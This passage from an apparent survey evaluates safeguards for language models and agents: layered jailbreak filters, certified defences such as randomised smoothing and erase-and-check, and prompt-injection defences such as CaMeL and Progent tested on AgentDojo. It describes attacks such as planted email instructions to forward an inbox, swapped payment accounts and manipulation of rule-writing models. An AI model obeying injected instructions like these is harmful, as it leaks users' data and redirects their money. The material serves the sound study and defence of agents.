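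An August 2026 study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure this overlap for seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model. They included a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes and a filter for improbable text. The study separates three questions:

- Do two safeguards fail on the same harmful requests when the attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard?
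- Do they fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker beat the whole system?

The formula applies only to the second question, whereas a company that uses the system needs the answer to the third.

On the first question, pairs of safeguards other than the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier for the attack than others, whatever the safeguard. The study found no pair that clearly failed together more often than this baseline, though it didn't show that any pair was independent.

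On the second question, four of the seven safeguards let nearly every attack prompt through unchanged. Two filters that never block anything will fail on the same prompts, even if their designs are very different.

The next table answers the third question. The refusals are for 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

| Safeguards | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
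| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| Best of the other six alone | 65% | 20% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six other safeguards to the guard model made no clear difference to security but more than tripled the refusals. Together, the six let through more requests than the 47% that had got past every one of them in separate tests. The full system also refused 23 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused, probably because some safeguards change how the model answers and so affect the others.

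Vicuna is an old model with weak safety training, and a stronger set of filters might combine better. The guard model's dominance also depended on the attack. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it on 19% of requests, so another layer might have been more useful against that attack.

Cunningham and colleagues report more encouraging evidence. The errors of their probe and their external classifier were less alike than those of two external classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks. These results come from about 7,000 recorded exchanges, so they answer the second question but not the third, which the team's bounty comes closer to answering.

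An extra stage doesn't always provide a second chance to stop an attack. In Anthropic's final version, the larger classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. To allow for this, Anthropic made the probe very sensitive. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times as much as the system finally flags.

Bayoumi and colleagues removed a similar gate, which had applied the other defences only to prompts that looked risky. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final design protects every prompt and has the model review its own answer. On a Qwen model, fixed prompts succeeded 9.7% of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 45.0% of requests, compared with 74.3% with no defence. The defence makes such attacks harder, but they are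 still practical. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 9.6% to 19.6%.

### Secrecy and access

Rando and colleagues worry that secrecy prevents rigorous testing, but developers can reply that disclosure helps attackers. The UK institute's 10-minute result supports the developers' argument, because its expert only had to find and apply a known attack. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of their paper for security reasons. Bayoumi and colleagues share their 664 successful attacks on defended models only on request.

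This is a strong argument for withholding working attacks, but a weaker one for hiding which version a tester attacked or what layers it had. Anthropic gave bounty participants a description of the system's architecture, and they still didn't find a universal jailbreak for the prototype.

One compromise is to give selected outsiders privileged access. For a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the UK AI Security Institute with malicious cyber requests. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the requests, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI have also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

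Testers with privileged access can learn more than ordinary users, and the developer can fix a weakness before the public hears of it. But the developer may choose the testers and the questions, and readers have to trust results they can't reproduce. The UK institute didn't name the two systems in its comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours, so customers can't use it to choose between products. Developers could reduce the reproducibility problem by keeping a frozen copy of each tested system for approved researchers to retest later.

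### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks developers may have to address. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also carry out and document adversarial testing using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art.

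The Act doesn't specify which attacks to run, how many attempts to allow or what success rate is acceptable. For high-risk systems, it leaves such details to technical standards, which European standards bodies had not finished by November 2025. That month, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

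## Checking defences that offer a guarantee

Testing a defence against attacks can't show that it works, so some researchers try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. A correct proof rules out the attacks it covers, but an evaluator must still check which attacks those are and whether the system in use meets the proof's assumptions.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a picture the most common label among its noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a change this label can withstand. Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the classifier gives the top label to a share *p_A* of noisy copies, and no other label gets more than *p_B*. The label can't change if the attacker's alteration is smaller than

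$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

*Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *Φ⁻¹*(0.9) is about 1.28 and *Φ⁻¹*(0.1) is about −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, *R* is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits these shares. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The classifier that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to this movement. With two labels, after a change of size *d*, the top label keeps at least a share

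$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the copies. In the example, a change of 0.3 could cut the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could cut it to 50%, where the other label draws level. The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it holds for a neural network of any size.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 colour values. An attacker who changes each by 8/255, as the usual CIFAR-10 test allows, moves the picture by √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The certificate in the example doesn't cover everything the test allows. It covers changes of 8/255 to at most 417 of the values, or of just under 3/255 to all of them. It also covers some changes that the test doesn't allow, such as raising a single value by 0.6.

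To certify a radius of 1.74 with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same label to more than 99.97% of the copies. More noise increases the radius if the share of copies given each label stays the same, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show this trade-off. Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius.

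| Radius | Certified and correct | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute *p_A* exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. In everyday use, the system can classify far fewer copies and abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. An attacker can make the vote close with a change slightly smaller than *R*, forcing the system to abstain without contradicting the certificate. A tester should ask whether the defence's owner counts an abstention as a failure.

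### A certificate for text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a certificate for text by limiting the number of tokens an attacker adds. Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Against an attacker who adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
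2. Delete the last token and run the filter again.
3. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the filter called any of these versions harmful.

One of the versions must be the original request without its suffix, so if the filter catches the plain request, no suffix of this length can get it past the check. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which a tester can measure without running any attacks. That rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the purpose. The two filters correctly passed at least 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively. Without the deletions, an adapted version of GCG reduced the small classifier's detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens.

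The 100% comes from 120 requests in the same collection as the classifier's training examples. Even for similar requests, no misses in 120 cases is consistent with a true miss rate of about 2.5%, and the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of requests.

The certificate also covers only added tokens. If an attacker translates a request or puts it into a cipher, deleting tokens won't restore the plain version. An attacker can also exceed the certificate's limit by adding a 21st token. Raising the limit takes little computation for suffixes, but much more if the attacker may scatter tokens through the prompt. For a 40-token prompt, covering a 20-token suffix takes 21 checks, while covering up to 20 scattered tokens takes about 620 billion. With the small classifier, allowing for just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that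 scattered tokens in this way.

### Following an email through CaMeL

Defences that use ordinary program code to limit an AI agent's actions can offer a guarantee too. The guarantee holds as long as the code blocks the action an injection is meant to trigger, even if it doesn't detect the injection.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two language models and a program interpreter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planning model writes a Python program that determines which tools to call, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't influence that program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Alice's latest email and send the budget file to the address she gives in it. The email also contains text that Alice pasted from a web page, including an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox.

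1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the file there.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so if it obeys the attacker, the worst it can do is return the wrong address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source. The budget file carries a label listing the people who may read it.
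5. Before the file goes out, the interpreter checks the address against that list. If the address isn't on it, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

The attacker can't add a step that forwards the inbox, because the program was complete before either model read the email. But the attacker may still supply a false address, so the safety of the budget file depends on the list in step 5.

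CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. No injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL uses nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### Progent's changing permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is more flexible. It keeps a list of permitted tools and arguments and blocks everything else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

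In one example, the user tells the agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email says, so the task would be hard to plan in advance. At first, the rules let the agent search only for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading emails and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent may try to obey, but the code blocks the attempt because no rule permits sending email.

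The attacker might also persuade the rule-writing model to permit the email. To guard against this, a logic solver compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that rules *P* allow, a change from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but not that the approved permissions are safe.

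Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. In this test, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The guarantee therefore did not help lower the rate, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the rules and the expansions, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so the burden on the user would be fairly small.

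The evaluation of Progent left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, in which the attacker steers the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel.

### Adaptive tests

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke offered a guarantee. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including one that told the rule-writing model to permit whatever tools the attack needed. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

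In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reported an independent test. Its adapted attack disguised the attacker's action as a necessary step the user had already authorised. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
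| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

An attacker who used the better attack in each application would average a 4.8% success rate. The workspace results don't measure Progent's effect, because the standard attack failed there even without a defence.

The test was also small, with eight user tasks per application and one model, Qwen2.5 7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. The adapted attack was a single handwritten template. The researchers didn't try an optimised attack such as GCG, or one that stayed within the agent's permissions. They state these limits clearly. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this type of defence.

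*AutoDojo* tested ten defences, including CaMeL, Progent and the similar systems DRIFT and ROPE, on five models. An attacker model revised each injection six times, given only the success rates of earlier versions. On GPT-4o mini, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28.0% against the filter PIGuard and 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. However, the attacker model had only six revisions per injection and wasn't told which defence was in use.

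### Whether the policy is right

Program code can enforce a rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Having a language model write the rules saves work but gives the attacker another target.

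Sometimes the user's request doesn't contain enough information for a rule that blocks the attack but still allows the task. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent has to take the account number from the file, so if an attacker has replaced the number, a rule that allows the payment will let the money go to the attacker. To prevent this, the policy needs information from elsewhere, such as a list of known suppliers.

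A tester also has to examine the version of a defence that a company runs. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the central ideas of CaMeL and Progent to agents that control a computer by running text commands in a shell. It tested each adaptation on 200 cases with each of five models, and neither clearly reduced the attack success rate. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own simplified versions, but a company that builds a "CaMeL-style" defence may also be simplifying the original.

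### Who decides what to trust

CaMeL's planning model is safe from injections only if it never reads untrusted text, so somebody has to correctly label which text is untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how this can fail when agents work together. An attacker plants an instruction in a database. One agent reads the database and passes the text to an email agent, whose planning model reads it directly. The attacker can then change the email agent's plan and make the agent send out private information.

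Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that CaMeL trusts the user's message completely, although a user might paste in text from a malicious page. They propose screening the message first. This may catch some attacks, but the screen is another filter that has to recognise malicious text, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Side channels

An agent can reveal private information without sending it to anyone. Suppose an agent reads a confidential email and then opens a particular web page only if the email mentions a merger. The request for the page contains no private data, so a check on its contents would allow it. But whoever runs the page learns about the merger from the visit.

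Errors can leak information in a similar way. If an attacker can make a program crash only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who sees that the next step never happens learns that the condition was met. The CaMeL paper demonstrates both kinds of leak in its own system. Tracking these indirect effects is possible in principle, but it complicates the code and makes it harder to verify. A tester should change only the private data and compare what an outsider can observe.

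### Harm through text alone

Neither CaMeL nor Progent is designed to stop an injection that changes only what the agent writes. For example, an attacker could plant text in a report so that the agent's summary misleads the user into a bad decision, even though the agent takes no forbidden action.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) separates the two problems. In its design, every input has a trust level that depends on its source: the system's operator, the user, a document or the web. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest level among them, so an instruction that draws on both the operator's words and a web page has only the web page's trust level. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed threshold.

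A program checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a less trusted source could authorise an action. A further argument extends the result to chains of any length. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that attackers can't tamper with the code.

For text, Shkolnikov could only measure the results. The design uses a language model to strip commands from untrusted inputs, then labels each input for the model that writes the answer. This cut the success rate of fixed injections from 73% to 6%. One injection that still succeeded made the model answer with a haiku when it should have summarised the relationship between two characters. Attacks adapted by another model succeeded up to 13% of the time, but that figure comes from only 30 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 30%. Shkolnikov also designed both the attacks and the defence.

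### Lost utility

The strictest defences work best when the agent can plan the whole task from the user's request. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as buying something after logging in and fetching a code from an email. The table gives results for agents based on GPT-4o, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

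| Defence | Tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| MetaSecAlign | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL's attack success rate of 0% means little here, because the agent did no useful work. Progent's task completion fell less with other models, and it completed 25% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so a version that could ask for help might do better. Several of these researchers also helped to develop DRIFT, which completed more tasks than CaMeL or Progent.

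They suggest that safety training may be more practical, because MetaSecAlign lost so little utility. But they used only a fixed attack, and they acknowledge that such attacks are fairly weak against the latest models. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time on AgentDojo. A buyer who chose MetaSecAlign based on this table would see its real utility, but an attack success rate far below what a determined attacker could achieve.

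The loss also affects ordinary tasks. In LaunchSafe's test, Progent cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. An agent that does less gives attackers fewer opportunities, so some of the improvement in security may come from lost ability. Lost ability is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Progent cut attack success by 84% but task completion by only 40%.

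### Are these defences harder to break?

An attacker can beat a filter by finding one wording that it misclassifies, and there are endless wordings to try. If the defence is instead a correct rule in program code, the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rule changed. LaunchSafe's researchers compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers dealt with it by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious text.

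The same researchers warn that the evidence for agents is limited. Most of these systems earned their reputation against fixed sets of attacks, as the twelve broken defences had. *AutoDojo* partly addresses this concern, because attacks that raised PIGuard's failure rate from 0% to 28.0% were much less effective against the defences that limit actions. But some of *AutoDojo*'s creators also developed DRIFT or ROPE, and nobody has yet attacked these systems with nearly as much effort as went into re-testing the twelve defences.

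That effort would also be better spent on other kinds of attack than on more rewording. A serious attacker of CaMeL or Progent would look for harmful results that the rules already permit, try to manipulate the model that writes the rules and the person who approves its changes, and try to get untrusted text labelled as trusted. LaunchSafe tried one handwritten attack of the second kind, and names attacks that use only permitted actions as its next experiment.
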